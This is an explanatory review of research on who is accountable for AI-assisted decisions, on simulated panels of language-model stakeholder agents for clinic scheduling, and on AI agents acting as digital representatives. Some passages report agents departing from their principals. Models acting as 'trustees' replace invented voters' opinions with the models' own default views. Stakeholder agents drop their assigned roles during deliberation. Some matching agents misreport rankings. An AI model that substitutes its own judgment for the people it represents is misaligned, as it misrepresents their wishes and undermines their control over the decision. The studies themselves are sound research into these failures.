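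In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) uses the term "oversight fallacy" for relying on a reviewer at the end of a process that others have already designed. He imagines a city that uses one AI platform to manage traffic, electricity, policing and investment. The platform sends patrols to districts with many recorded incidents, the patrols record more incidents, and the platform sends more patrols. Meanwhile, infrastructure investment moves towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. An official who checked each decision might find nothing wrong with any of them.

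Santoro separates administrative errors, such as poor data, from political ones, such as failing to decide how much efficiency the city should give up for fairness. A reviewer may catch some administrative errors, but she can't correct a political one by rejecting a single patrol route, because the mistake lies in the goals that officials gave the system. Santoro therefore wants officials to decide in advance what the system may optimise, which data it may use and when it must stop and involve a person.

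A responsibility gap and misplaced blame can occur in the same case. The referee might lose her job while the people who set her five-minute limit are never questioned. To avoid this, investigators would have to consider everyone who could have prevented the error, including those who chose the model, wrote its instructions and set reviewers' time limits.

### Whom people blame

Nyilasy and colleagues tested how people assign blame in four experiments with 1,801 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. Participants read about a bank employee who handled loan applications in a team of two, with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found the team responsible for a mistake but did not reveal which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant the employee was more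 responsible.

| Experiment | Participants | Who the employee was | Score with AI partner | Score with human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | 602 | Someone else | About 65 | About 53 |
| 3 | 296 | The participant | 59 | 48 |
| 4, first version | 601 in both versions | The participant | 56 | 45 |
| 4, second version | | Someone else | 64 | 55 |

In every case, the employee received more of the blame when her partner was an AI. This was true even when participants had to blame themselves, and whether the team had falsified clients' finances or merely mixed up file numbers. So these participants filled the responsibility gap by holding the employee responsible, although nothing in the story suggested that she had done anything wrong.

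Participants disagreed more than the averages show. In the first experiment, participants with an AI partner still put slightly less than half of the blame on themselves on average, but their answers varied much more than those of participants with a human partner (a standard deviation of 33 points against 24). An even split is an obvious answer when the partner is human and there is no further information, whereas some participants with an AI partner evidently blamed themselves heavily and others blamed the machine.

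The researchers attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, because participants saw the AI as less free to choose. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points. But participants rated autonomy after assigning blame, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. How much of a mind the partner seemed to have did not explain the result. If autonomy is the cause, people may shift blame back towards AI as agents begin to act with less instruction, though the experiments did not test this.

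The scale also ran only between two team members, so participants couldn't blame the bank for its procedures or the vendor for its model. In a real case at the clinic, patients might blame the clinic most. Imagined scenarios can't show what a manager, a jury or a licensing board would do after hearing evidence, but they do suggest that a reviewer in Nevada would be unwise to expect the public to excuse her because a machine wrote the draft.

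### What people would trade for a human worker

In another experiment, reported in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people in the United States to act as managers and assign projects to a human or an AI. For each of 63 projects, participants saw how the two compared in accuracy, with a gap of up to 35 points either way, and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with her normal work, on a scale from −100 to 100.

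Participants were willing to give up some accuracy for the worker's sake. About 3.5 points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy, so an AI that was 10 points more accurate would lose its advantage if the human enjoyed the project about 35 points more. Participants gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant task than to giving her a pleasant one.

A second group of 600 people made the same kind of choice for projects with low, medium or high stakes. The enjoyment needed to offset a point of accuracy rose from 3.0 at low stakes to 4.0 at medium and 6.1 at high stakes. Even at high stakes, people still gave enjoyment some weight.

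Collins and colleagues also gave the choices to 21 language models. All of them put more weight on accuracy as the stakes rose, but most changed much more than people did. At low stakes, 17 gave the worker's enjoyment more weight than people did. At high stakes, 19 gave it less, and five never chose the less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment. A clinic that asked a model to divide work between staff and software would therefore probably get a different division from the one its managers would choose, and the result would depend on the model.

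The participants were not real managers, and they received exact figures that real managers rarely have. The experiment also left out the people the work affects. The man at the clinic might accept a less accurate decision in return for a conversation with a doctor, but he has less reason to accept one because the doctor enjoys making it. A preference for human workers therefore differs from a belief that patients or citizens have a right to a human decision.

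### Acceptance and the right to decide

Public opinion can end the use of a system that works well. Huq describes a machine-learning tool that Flint, Michigan, used to find defective water pipes. In 2018, the city stopped using it under pressure from residents and returned to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The tool had lost perceived legitimacy, and some residents probably kept defective pipes for longer because the city dropped it.

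The city had the right to stop using the tool, and residents were entitled to press for that through their local government, even though their distrust did not show that the tool was inaccurate or that the city had no right to use it. A survey answer records what someone thinks of a described arrangement, often after a minute's reading, and doesn't authorise anyone to do anything. If it did, a model could gain or lose the right to decide as opinion changed, even if it worked exactly as before.

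Preferences of this kind do change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may give way to demands for decisions by AI. People may also accept or reject a system for bad reasons. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that members of a privileged majority may prefer human profiling because they expect human officials to be biased in their favour. Their preference would then be evidence that human decisions are unfair. Similarly, most people might accept a model whose mistakes fell mainly on a small minority.

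Surveys and experiments are still useful to anyone designing a procedure. Huq cites research linking the chance to be heard by an official with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, although later work has challenged it. If a government ignored strong opposition, people might stop applying for benefits or might appeal every refusal. Opinion research can also show which part of an arrangement people object to, such as the lack of a hearing, and officials may be able to change that part.

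Public opinion also has a limited role in creating new rights. Shany (2023) examines how lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights, and applies the same tests to a right to a human decision. The tests include a moral claim, an analysis of the problem the right would solve, and broad political support. A survey in which 80% of people wanted a human judge would be some evidence of support, but campaigners would still have to explain what a human judge owes a defendant that a model could not provide.

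## Simulated panels of stakeholders with conflicting objectives

When a clinic schedules appointments, patients want short waits, staff want no overtime, and managers want low costs. Booking appointments close together keeps the doctor busy but fills the waiting room. Spreading them out shortens waits, but the clinic pays for idle time and the last patient may be pushed past closing time. No schedule is best for everyone, and the clinic lacks the commonly accepted loss function that the formal models of when to replace a person assume.

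The clinic could ask its patients and staff how much each aim matters to them, but surveys are slow, and the answers may change with how busy the clinic is. Some researchers have instead built panels of *stakeholder agents*. Each is a language model prompted to argue or score on behalf of a type of interested party, such as patients or managers. It represents that type, unlike an agent built from one real person's data.

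### Three schedules and two sets of weights

This illustration uses invented figures. The clinic has three possible schedules and gives each a loss for waiting and a loss for overtime, where lower is better. Patients give waiting a weight of 0.8 and overtime 0.2, while staff give waiting 0.3 and overtime 0.7.

| Schedule | Waiting loss | Overtime loss | Score with patients' weights | Score with staff's weights | Score with average weights |
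|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 3.20 | 6.20 | 4.70 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 5.40 | 3.90 | 4.65 |
| C | 4.5 | 5 | 4.60 | 4.85 | 4.725 |

An option is *Pareto optimal* if no other available option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three schedules pass this test. A fourth schedule with losses of 5 and 6 would fail, because C is better on both. The test rules out options that nobody should want, but it doesn't determine which of the others to choose.

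The usual way to choose is a *weighted sum*. If w is the weight on waiting, then

score = w × (waiting loss) + (1 − w) × (overtime loss)

and the clinic picks the schedule with the lowest score. Patients would pick A and staff would pick B. The average of their weights is 0.55 for waiting and 0.45 for overtime, which gives B by a margin of 0.05. If the average weight on waiting were 0.56, A would win.

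The *robust* choice is the schedule whose worst (highest) score over a range of weights is lowest. Each schedule's score is linear in w, so its worst score is always at one end of the range. With weights on waiting from 0.3 to 0.8, the worst scores are 6.2 for A, 5.4 for B and 4.85 for C, so the robust choice is C.

C never has the lowest weighted sum of losses. If the clinic used A on three days out of eight and B on the other five, its average waiting loss would be 4.5, the same as C's, and its average overtime loss would be 4.875, slightly lower than C's. Whatever the weights, A or B scores at least as well as this mixture, and one of them always beats C. A manager who tried different weights to find a compromise would therefore never find C, the schedule that neither side dislikes very much.

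The robust choice still depends on someone's judgements. If the clinic measured overtime on a scale with twice as many points, every overtime loss would double and the robust choice would be B. The rule also ignores how many people hold each view, so five staff members count as much as 500 patients.

### Ratings from three agents

Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested whether stakeholder agents can supply the weights. In their first experiment, they gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small model they ran on their own computers, three roles at an outpatient clinic. The intake agent's objective was timely access for patients, the provider agent's was a sustainable workload for the doctor, and the scheduler agent's was efficient use of the clinic's capacity.

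Each agent rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime from 1 to 9. The researchers converted each rating into a weight by dividing it by the sum of the three, so ratings of 8, 4 and 4 would become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. They wrote ten descriptions of a clinic's day, each in a balanced version, one with longer waits and one with more overtime. In a fourth condition, the agents saw no description.

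The agents' initial ratings were sensible. When the description showed waits 25 to 40 minutes longer, the agents rated waiting 0.5 to 0.7 points higher. When it showed a later time of day and 35 to 55 more minutes of overtime, they rated overtime 1.7 to 3.0 points higher. Each agent also gave the aim that matched its role more weight than the other agents did.

### What deliberation did to the roles

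The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one procedure, they saw only each other's ratings. In another, they also exchanged a one-sentence reason and an objection to another agent's position. For comparison, Boresta and colleagues used a formula without a model, which moved each rating 35% of the way towards the panel's average in every round.

To check whether the agents kept to their roles, they compared the weight each agent gave its own role's aim with the average weight the other two agents gave that aim. With three agents in four conditions, this produced 12 comparisons.

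| Ratings | Agent gave its own aim more weight than the others did | Unclear | Agent gave its own aim less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging ratings | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging ratings and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After plain averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

With no clinic description, for example, the intake agent at first gave waiting 14 percentage points more weight than the other two agents. After the agents exchanged ratings, it gave waiting 3 points less than they did. With plain averaging instead, it still gave waiting 4 points more. Averaging was bound to preserve the roles, because it shrinks the differences between agents' ratings without changing their order. The comparison is still useful because it shows that agents can move closer together without losing their roles.

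In every round, the prompts told the agents to stay faithful to their roles and not to move merely to create consensus. The agents often failed to reach consensus. In the version with more overtime, their weights were about twice as far apart after deliberation as before. The intake agent was no longer the one pressing for shorter waits, so the continued disagreement could mislead an observer into thinking the agents were defending their roles.

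Deliberation also made the agents less responsive to conditions at the clinic. Before deliberation, longer waits raised the agents' rating for waiting by an average of 0.59 points. This rise fell to 0.29 points after the agents exchanged ratings and to 0.19 after they exchanged arguments. For overtime, the rise fell from 2.51 points to 0.98 and 1.27, respectively. The agents may have been responding more to each other than to the clinic. In the last two rounds of argument, 96% of valid responses cited another agent's argument, but in the version with longer waits, only 9% listed the waiting time among the facts the agent had used.

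Groups of models also agree too easily in other settings. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared groups of agents with 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken. About 51% of the human groups reached full consensus, compared with 85% of groups using a chat model and 96% of those using a reasoning model. Too much agreement is more harmful on a panel meant to show how people's interests differ than on a reasoning task, where one answer may be right.

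### From weights to schedules

Boresta and colleagues then used the weights to schedule seven patients, whose appointments totalled 291 minutes, in a 300-minute session. The 120 possible schedules produced only five distinct Pareto-optimal outcomes. These ranged from 22 minutes of total patient waiting with 29 minutes of overtime for the doctor to 86 minutes of waiting with no overtime. The table gives the total waiting time, in minutes, for the schedule chosen with average weights. Where the robust rule led to a different schedule, that schedule's waiting time follows the arrow.

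| Source of the weights | Balanced | Longer waits | More overtime | No description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ratings | 86 → 50 | 72 → 50 | 86 → 72 | 72 → 50 |
| After exchanging ratings | 23 | 23 | 50 → 23 | 50 → 23 |
| After exchanging arguments | 23 | 23 | 50 → 23 | 23 |
| Plain averaging | 86 | 72 → 50 | 86 → 72 | 72 → 50 |

The two rules chose different schedules in ten of the sixteen cases. In all ten, the robust schedule had less waiting and more idle time, and in most it had more overtime. Waiting fell by 14 to 36 minutes, or about two to five minutes per patient. The robust schedule scored 0.01% to 8.1% worse under the average weights, but its worst score over the range was 1.0% to 9.9% better.

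The choice of procedure often mattered more than the choice of rule. For the balanced clinic, average weights led to no overtime and 86 minutes of waiting when they came from the initial ratings, but to 16 minutes of overtime and 23 minutes of waiting after either kind of deliberation. The prompts described the same three roles throughout, so a manager could reverse the clinic's policy just by adding deliberation.

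The researchers also had to decide how to compare different kinds of minutes, and they treated 120 minutes of total waiting as equivalent to 60 minutes of idle time or overtime. The agents never saw these scales, so an agent that rated waiting and overtime equally had not agreed that a minute of overtime matters twice as much as a minute of a patient's waiting.

### Choices between emergency department designs

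In a second experiment, Boresta and colleagues tried to infer from agents' choices how much overtime they would accept to save patients ten minutes, which a rating of 8 for waiting doesn't show. They took eleven designs for an emergency department from an earlier simulation study. Each opened a unit for minor injuries for a different number of hours a week, and designs with longer opening hours had shorter average waits. Agents playing a patient, a physician and an operations manager chose between two designs at a time and saw each pair in both orders. The models were Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Qwen3.5-27B.

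The researchers fitted a formula to each agent's choices on 24 pairs:

log-odds of choosing the design with the shorter wait = a × (waiting time saved) − b × (extra opening hours) + g × (order)

Order is +1 if that design came first and −1 if it came second. The fitted weight on waiting is a/(a + b). They then used the formula to predict new choices on the other 31 pairs and compared it with a simpler formula that used only the order. Separately, they gave each agent ten choices in which one design had both a shorter wait and fewer opening hours, so the right answer was obvious.

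| Model and role | Chose the first option | Chose the same design in both orders | Obvious choices right | Outcomes improved prediction | Weight on waiting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 87% | 26% | 7 of 10 | Unclear | 0.70 (0 to 1) |
| 9B, physician | 90% | 19% | 9 of 10 | Unclear | 1.00 (0 to 1) |
| 9B, operations | 85% | 23% | 8 of 10 | Unclear | 1.00 (0.55 to 1) |
| 27B, patient | 82% | 35% | 10 of 10 | Yes | 0.75 (0.71 to 1) |
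| 27B, physician | 82% | 29% | 10 of 10 | Unclear | 0.72 (0.67 to 1) |
| 27B, operations | 69% | 61% | 10 of 10 | Yes | 0.64 (0.58 to 0.80) |

The agents chose the first option between 69% and 90% of the time, whereas an agent that ignored the order would choose it half the time. The smaller model made six mistakes on the obvious choices, all when the better design was presented second. Knowing the waiting times and opening hours clearly improved the predictions for only two of the six combinations of model and role, both with the larger model.

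A simple repeat test would have missed most of this and could have made the agents' preferences look stable. When the agents saw the same pair again in the same order, they gave the same answer between 75% and 90% of the time.

Boresta and colleagues re-estimated each weight about 1,000 times, then used the average for the average rule and the 95% interval for the robust rule. The two rules led to different designs in five of the six combinations. With the larger model as the patient, the unit closed for 18 more hours a week under the robust rule than under the average rule, and the average wait was 1.1 minutes longer. With the larger model as the operations manager, the unit closed for 8 more hours and the wait was 1.0 minute longer. The biggest change was 26 hours and 2.1 minutes, with the smaller model as the operations manager.

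These differences depended partly on which single weight was compared with the robust rule. With the larger model, the weight fitted to the original choices led to the same design as the robust rule in all three roles. For the operations manager, the preferred design switched at a weight of 0.658, which is between the original estimate of 0.645 and the average of 0.662.

When the smaller model played the patient or physician, the interval ran from 0 to 1, so its choices hadn't ruled out any weight. The robust rule still selected a design, one of four in the set that no weighted sum could select. It would have selected the same design without any agents. A robust rule protects a decision against uncertainty about the weights, but it can't make up for preferences the agents' choices didn't reveal.

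### How general the order effect is

All the models in these experiments were small, so the exact rates may not apply to the best current ones. Other experiments suggest that order effects vary greatly between models and tasks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 sets of choices in which models picked between two texts. Order decided 8% to 84% of the choices in each set, with a median of 40%. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), an option's position in a randomly ordered list affected most models only slightly. It affected people more, so replacing the agents with a human panel would not remove the problem.

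*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position mattered mainly when two options were close in value. The emergency department designs fit this pattern, since each was better on one objective and worse on the other, and the larger model made no mistakes when one design was better on both. Stakeholders need a panel mainly for close trade-offs, where order has the most influence, and seldom to reject a plan that is worse for everyone.

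A clinic could show every pair in both orders and record no preference when the agent's choice changes with the order. With the agents that Boresta and colleagues tested, this would have left between 39% and 81% of the comparisons without a preference.

### Systems with an agent for each stakeholder

Other researchers have designed whole systems around stakeholder agents. In *HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025), a bank's customer, chief credit officer, business manager, data scientist, audit manager and ethics manager each have an agent, and a controller passes requests between them. A conventional decision tree, not the agents, approves or refuses each loan application. The agents let people question the tree or change its goals in ordinary language. Each action can be traced to a human role.

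The main test was a scripted dialogue. The business manager asks for fewer credit losses, and the data scientist adds the applicant's ZIP code to the decision tree because it improves the predictions. The manager approves the new version without noticing that a ZIP code can stand in for income or ethnicity. A customer complains, the system refers the complaint to the ethics manager, and the bank removes the ZIP code. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta ran five such dialogues from start to finish, held 36 simulated conversations with the agents and inspected the logs.

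The test showed that a complaint can reach the right person and leave a record. Because the script had a customer notice the ZIP code, the test could not show whether real customers would notice it. The researchers acknowledge that scripted scenarios and a single dataset limit how far their results apply to other settings.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for public policy that reports disagreement as a result. One module proposes a list of affected groups and the values each would hold. Agents playing these groups then debate the policy under formal rules. For example, an objection must quote the claim it attacks, and succeeds if nobody answers it. The final report sets out what the remaining proposals would mean under several value systems, so an official can see who would lose from each one. This avoids the pressure to agree, but a language model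 may still choose who takes part, and the debate can't recover an interest the model left out. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tried the system on three kinds of task but report no measure of how well it did, and they warn that its output is not a public consultation.

A panel can also look for a stable outcome instead of an agreed one. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen and Zhang, 2026) has each agent repeatedly choose its best response to what the others have done so far. This suits competitive situations, where each side needs a plan its rivals can't exploit. But a stable outcome, in which nobody gains by changing course alone, can still be bad for everyone, so it is a poor substitute for a fair compromise.

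### One agent for each patient

Giving each person a separate agent can make the result worse for the group. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated a fully booked clinic in which urgent patients needed appointments before a deadline. To fit one in, an agent had to move a routine patient to another time. A case succeeded if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the routine patient got a new one. They compared giving every caller a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve all callers.

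The separate agents succeeded less often than the coordinator with both Claude Opus 5 (70.5% of cases against 84.3%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (65.3% against 74.2%), which were among the strongest models of mid-2026. Poor communication explains only part of the gap. When Opus 5's agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked the urgent patient on a later day to avoid moving a routine one. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, Opus 5's agents did better if they could not message each other.

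Paliskara and colleagues then told the separate agents to give urgent patients a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Only the separate agents received these instructions, so a coordinator given them might have done as well. The instructions worked partly because the designers had already decided that an urgent patient's need justified moving someone else, so the agents no longer had to resolve that conflict themselves.

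### Comparing a panel with real people

Boresta and colleagues checked whether their agents were consistent, responded to the clinic's conditions and kept to their roles. They did not ask real patients, doctors or managers for the same ratings, so an agent could pass every consistency test and still represent patients badly. They acknowledge that the weights may not match what such people want. The tests of HADA and KITA AI have the same gap. *Fair Agents* (2026), which discusses systems that serve several groups at once, notes that researchers have done little work on how to identify and confirm stakeholders' values.

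*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025) compared a simulated panel's judgements with real decisions. Its stakeholder agents scored 102 investment proposals that members of an online investment organisation had already voted on. With GPT-5, the panel agreed with the members on 53 proposals, whereas approving every proposal would have matched their votes on 70. The paper also penalised wrong approvals ten times as heavily as wrong rejections. On that measure GPT-5 had the lowest total penalty of the seven models, at 76, but rejecting every proposal would have given a penalty of 70. Neither result suggests that the panel had captured what the members wanted, though the members may not have voted wisely.

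A closer test for a clinic would put the same questions to agents and staff. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey in which 137 American physicians chose which preventive services to discuss with a patient when time was short. Seven models from 2025 answered as 137 invented physicians with a similar mix of ages, sexes and experience. The agents ranked the services much as the physicians had, with an average correlation of 0.83. They matched the physicians in 94% of cases where the physicians largely agreed on whether to discuss a service, but in only 21% of cases where the physicians were divided.

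The agents' ratings also varied much less than the physicians'. In a short visit, 38% of the physicians but only 9% of the agents would probably have raised diet, exercise and weight. A manager who relied on such a panel would learn what doctors agree on, which she could probably have found in a guideline, but would underestimate how many of them would make time to talk about diet.

Real patients also differ from one another more than simulated ones do. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients and compared their answers with those of real respondents who had the same total score. The real respondents' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much. On a standard depression questionnaire, real people with high scores answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, because most lack some of the symptoms. The models gave that answer at most 4.5% of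 the time. Larger models and different prompts reduced the problem but did not remove it.

A single patient agent at the clinic would likewise tend to represent a typical patient. It would represent neither the man who wants his tablets without a visit nor the frail patient who values a long appointment, and a second patient agent with the same prompt would probably give much the same responses. In simulated interviews, giving the model a real person's pattern of symptoms to put into words restored between half and two-thirds of the variation.

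## Tests of agents against the people they represent

A patient agent on a simulated panel represents patients in general, so no particular patient can say that it misrepresented him. A *digital representative* is a model meant to act for one identified person, using data about that person. Researchers can test it by running the same decision once with the person and once with the agent, then comparing the results.

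### The same outcome rather than the same words

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define what such an agent has to achieve. The Google DeepMind researchers, who first presented this work in 2023, start from a *decision mechanism*, which is any procedure that turns what the members of a group say or do into an outcome. A vote is one example and a mediated discussion is another. An agent represents someone well if putting it in her place leaves the outcome equivalent, meaning that the members can expect the same payoffs from it. The shortfall is measured in the worst case:

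gap = the largest difference, over a set of mechanisms and payoff functions, between the expected payoffs with the real people and with the agents

Jarrett and colleagues think an alternative test, checking whether the agent copies the person's words, is too strict, because an agent can phrase an objection differently without changing what the group decides. The test can also be too lenient, because slight differences between a near-copy and the person at each step can add up to a different outcome over several rounds of discussion. Jarrett and colleagues prove that every exact copy passes the outcome test, and that other agents pass it too if the mechanism ignores some feature of what people say, such as their style.

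The result depends on which mechanisms the test includes. Suppose ten colleagues all want the clinic to open on Saturdays, but one colleague's agent votes against it. Under majority rule the clinic opens anyway, so the agent passes. If the vote must be unanimous, the clinic stays closed on Saturdays, so the agent fails.

### Agents that write a person's objections

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of three to five, people wrote opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted a statement that the group might accept. Each person then critiqued the statement, and the model revised it. The researchers trained agents to write these critiques.

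The researchers fine-tuned two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on about 80% of the discussions. They tested the agents on people and questions not in the training data, and used the same two models without fine-tuning as baselines. One participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model's response included the same concern, while the smaller one's response only expressed agreement with the draft.

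Replacing the real critiques with ones from models that had not been fine-tuned markedly changed the group's predicted agreement with the final statement. Critiques from the fine-tuned models changed it little or not at all, even when they replaced every real critique. A separate model that judged how well the statements matched the group's views also ranked those based on the larger fine-tuned model's critiques higher.

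This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Each agent received the person's own opinion on the question, so it only had to predict her reaction to a draft. Another model estimated how much people would agree with the result, and nobody asked them. The mediator also tended to disregard unusual critiques, so an agent that misrepresented someone with an unusual objection might have changed nothing. That agent would pass the outcome test, although the person's complaint would be with the mediator. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulating discussions and warn against using them as substitutes for human accountability.

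### Delegates and trustees

The outcome test assumes that an agent should do what the person would have done. Political theorists call such a representative a *delegate*. A *trustee* does what it judges to be in the person's interest, even if she would have chosen otherwise. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 100 invented American voters and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet.

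As a delegate, the model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored how a "yes" and a "no" would affect the voter's welfare. In one version, it gave each option a short-term and a long-term score. The researchers combined these in a weighted sum, and the trustee chose the option with the higher total. If "yes" scored 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and "no" scored 60 and 50, the trustee would vote "yes" if the short term had less than half the weight. In a second version, the model scored six five-year periods, and the researchers varied how quickly later periods lost weight.

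Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view, without any voter profile. These default views leaned liberal on contested policies, and a trustee that gave the long term most weight moved towards them. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Support for universal healthcare, state pensions and housing for homeless people also rose, to nearly 100% in most models. The size of the shift varied between voters.

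| Invented voters | Agreement with the model's default view, as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, the trustee usually moved towards the experts' view. Fulay and colleagues see this as a benefit that accompanies the bias. But every model's default view on these questions matched the experts', so the same pull towards the default could explain both this shift and the bias. A better test would use questions on which the model's default is wrong.

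Claude Sonnet was an exception on the minimum wage, where it moved slightly away from its default, and so was GPT-4o-mini on tariffs, where its votes changed with the wording. Because the voters were invented, nobody could check whether the delegate predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustee served their interests. The study does show that telling a model to consider a conservative voter's long-term good can lead it to replace the voter's opinion with its own.

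### When it pays to send an agent

Even a perfectly willing delegate needs to know what its user wants, and explaining this takes effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people, Alice and Bob, who each send an agent to settle a joint decision such as how to spend a weekend. Each preference is a number. An agent starts from the model's guess about people in general and moves towards its user's preference as she reveals more:

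agent's position = k × (user's preference) + (1 − k) × (model's guess)

The decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person loses the squared distance between her preference and the decision, plus a penalty for informing her agent. Revealing everything would carry an infinite penalty, so nobody does, and k stays below 1.

The table applies the cost function from their simulations to three illustrative pairs of preferences. The model's guess is 0, and k equals the share of information revealed.

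| Alice and Bob want | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Decision through agents | Decision in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 67% | 67% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 and 1 | 81% | 0% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 and −3 | 89% | 89% | 0 | 0 |

When the two people want the same thing, each relies partly on the other to explain it, and the decision falls short of what both want. When they disagree, each reveals more to counter the other's influence on the decision. In the third row their efforts cancel out, and the decision is the same as if neither had told an agent anything.

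Bob does best in the second row. He tells his agent nothing, yet the decision is closer to his preference than if both had attended. Alice does worse, because her agent only partly conveys what she wants. Chen and colleagues prove that agents never reduce the pair's combined loss from the decision itself, so any overall gain must come from saved effort. In this example, the pair gain if the effort of attending exceeds about 1.4 for each of them, but Alice gains only if hers exceeds about 3.8. People with unusual preferences thus have to work harder to be represented, and may still do worse than if they had attended.

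### Lying to one's own agent

Alice and Bob can withhold information in this model but can't lie. If they could, Bob would have a reason to do so. Suppose both attend, Alice honestly says 3, and the decision is the average of their answers. If Bob says −1 instead of 1, the average is 1, which is the decision he wants.

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* works out when someone would also lie to the agent that represents him. The 2026 paper proves that the most he can gain by lying equals the agent's *within-range regret*, which is how much better the agent could have done for him with another message it was able to send. An agent free to bargain for Bob would report −1 on its own, so he could safely tell it the truth. If a rule makes the agent pass on whatever he tells it, he gains by telling it −1. Requiring agents to be honest can therefore move the lie from the agent to its user. The paper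 also proves that, in general, no restriction on an agent can at once actually bind it, keep its user truthful and preserve everything the agent could do for him.

Whether lying helps also depends on the procedure. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents rank the partners they wanted under several matching rules. Under the Boston mechanism, where a false ranking can help an agent, some agents misreported and often got a partner they liked at least as well, which left others worse off. Under a more complicated rule that also allowed manipulation, misreporting often left the agent itself worse off.

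*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested how a user's instructions to an agent affect its influence in a discussion. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents for invented people divided a budget among four priorities. An agent had more influence if its user told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if it spoke later. Stating the preferred budget in numbers also helped, but exaggerated numbers helped less than honest ones.

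An agent's influence also depended on its underlying model. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four rival models, and agents based on Mistral Large had the least. If people bring their own agents to a decision, those who can afford a better model or write better instructions may get more of what they want.

### How agents and people compromise

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 400 pairs of agents with 764 people who had played the same game in pairs. Players searched for food along nine locations, with bigger rewards and a higher risk of attack further out. They first played alone. Then the two members of each pair chose locations separately, foraged at the midpoint between their choices and shared the result. The agents all used Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, with instructions that made them cautious,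 neutral or bold.

On average, agents moved about half a location towards their partners, and people moved slightly less. Among people the bolder partner moved further, but among agents the more cautious one did.

People and agents also moved toward the compromise differently. For each extra location between them, two people closed about 0.37 of a location on the next turn, while two agents closed 0.08. When a partner had just moved one location closer, people moved about 0.15 of a location toward them. Agents moved 0.02, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

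After each turn, players divided the credit or blame. Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who gave their partner's wishes more weight showed less of this bias, but among agents the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the distance between partners. The agents also divided responsibility equally on 74% of turns. Asking an agent how responsible it was would therefore reveal little about how it had treated its partner.

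None of these agents represented an identified person, and the study tested only one model, but it shows why an outcome test should cover several kinds of partner. Someone who makes a small concession and waits for one in return may get a fair deal from a person and nothing from an agent that doesn't respond, even though the person and the agent would reach similar averages in this game. Okada and colleagues did not pair agents with people, so this remains untested.

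### Patients who cannot speak

Suppose the man from the clinic has a severe stroke and can't communicate. His doctors doubt that he would want to be resuscitated if his heart stopped. His wife wants them to try everything, and he left no instructions. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that in many countries she must apply *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what he would have chosen if he could, rather than what she wants or thinks best for him. She therefore acts as a delegate, not a trustee.

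Relatives are often poor delegates. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close family. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes them as no more reliable than chance.

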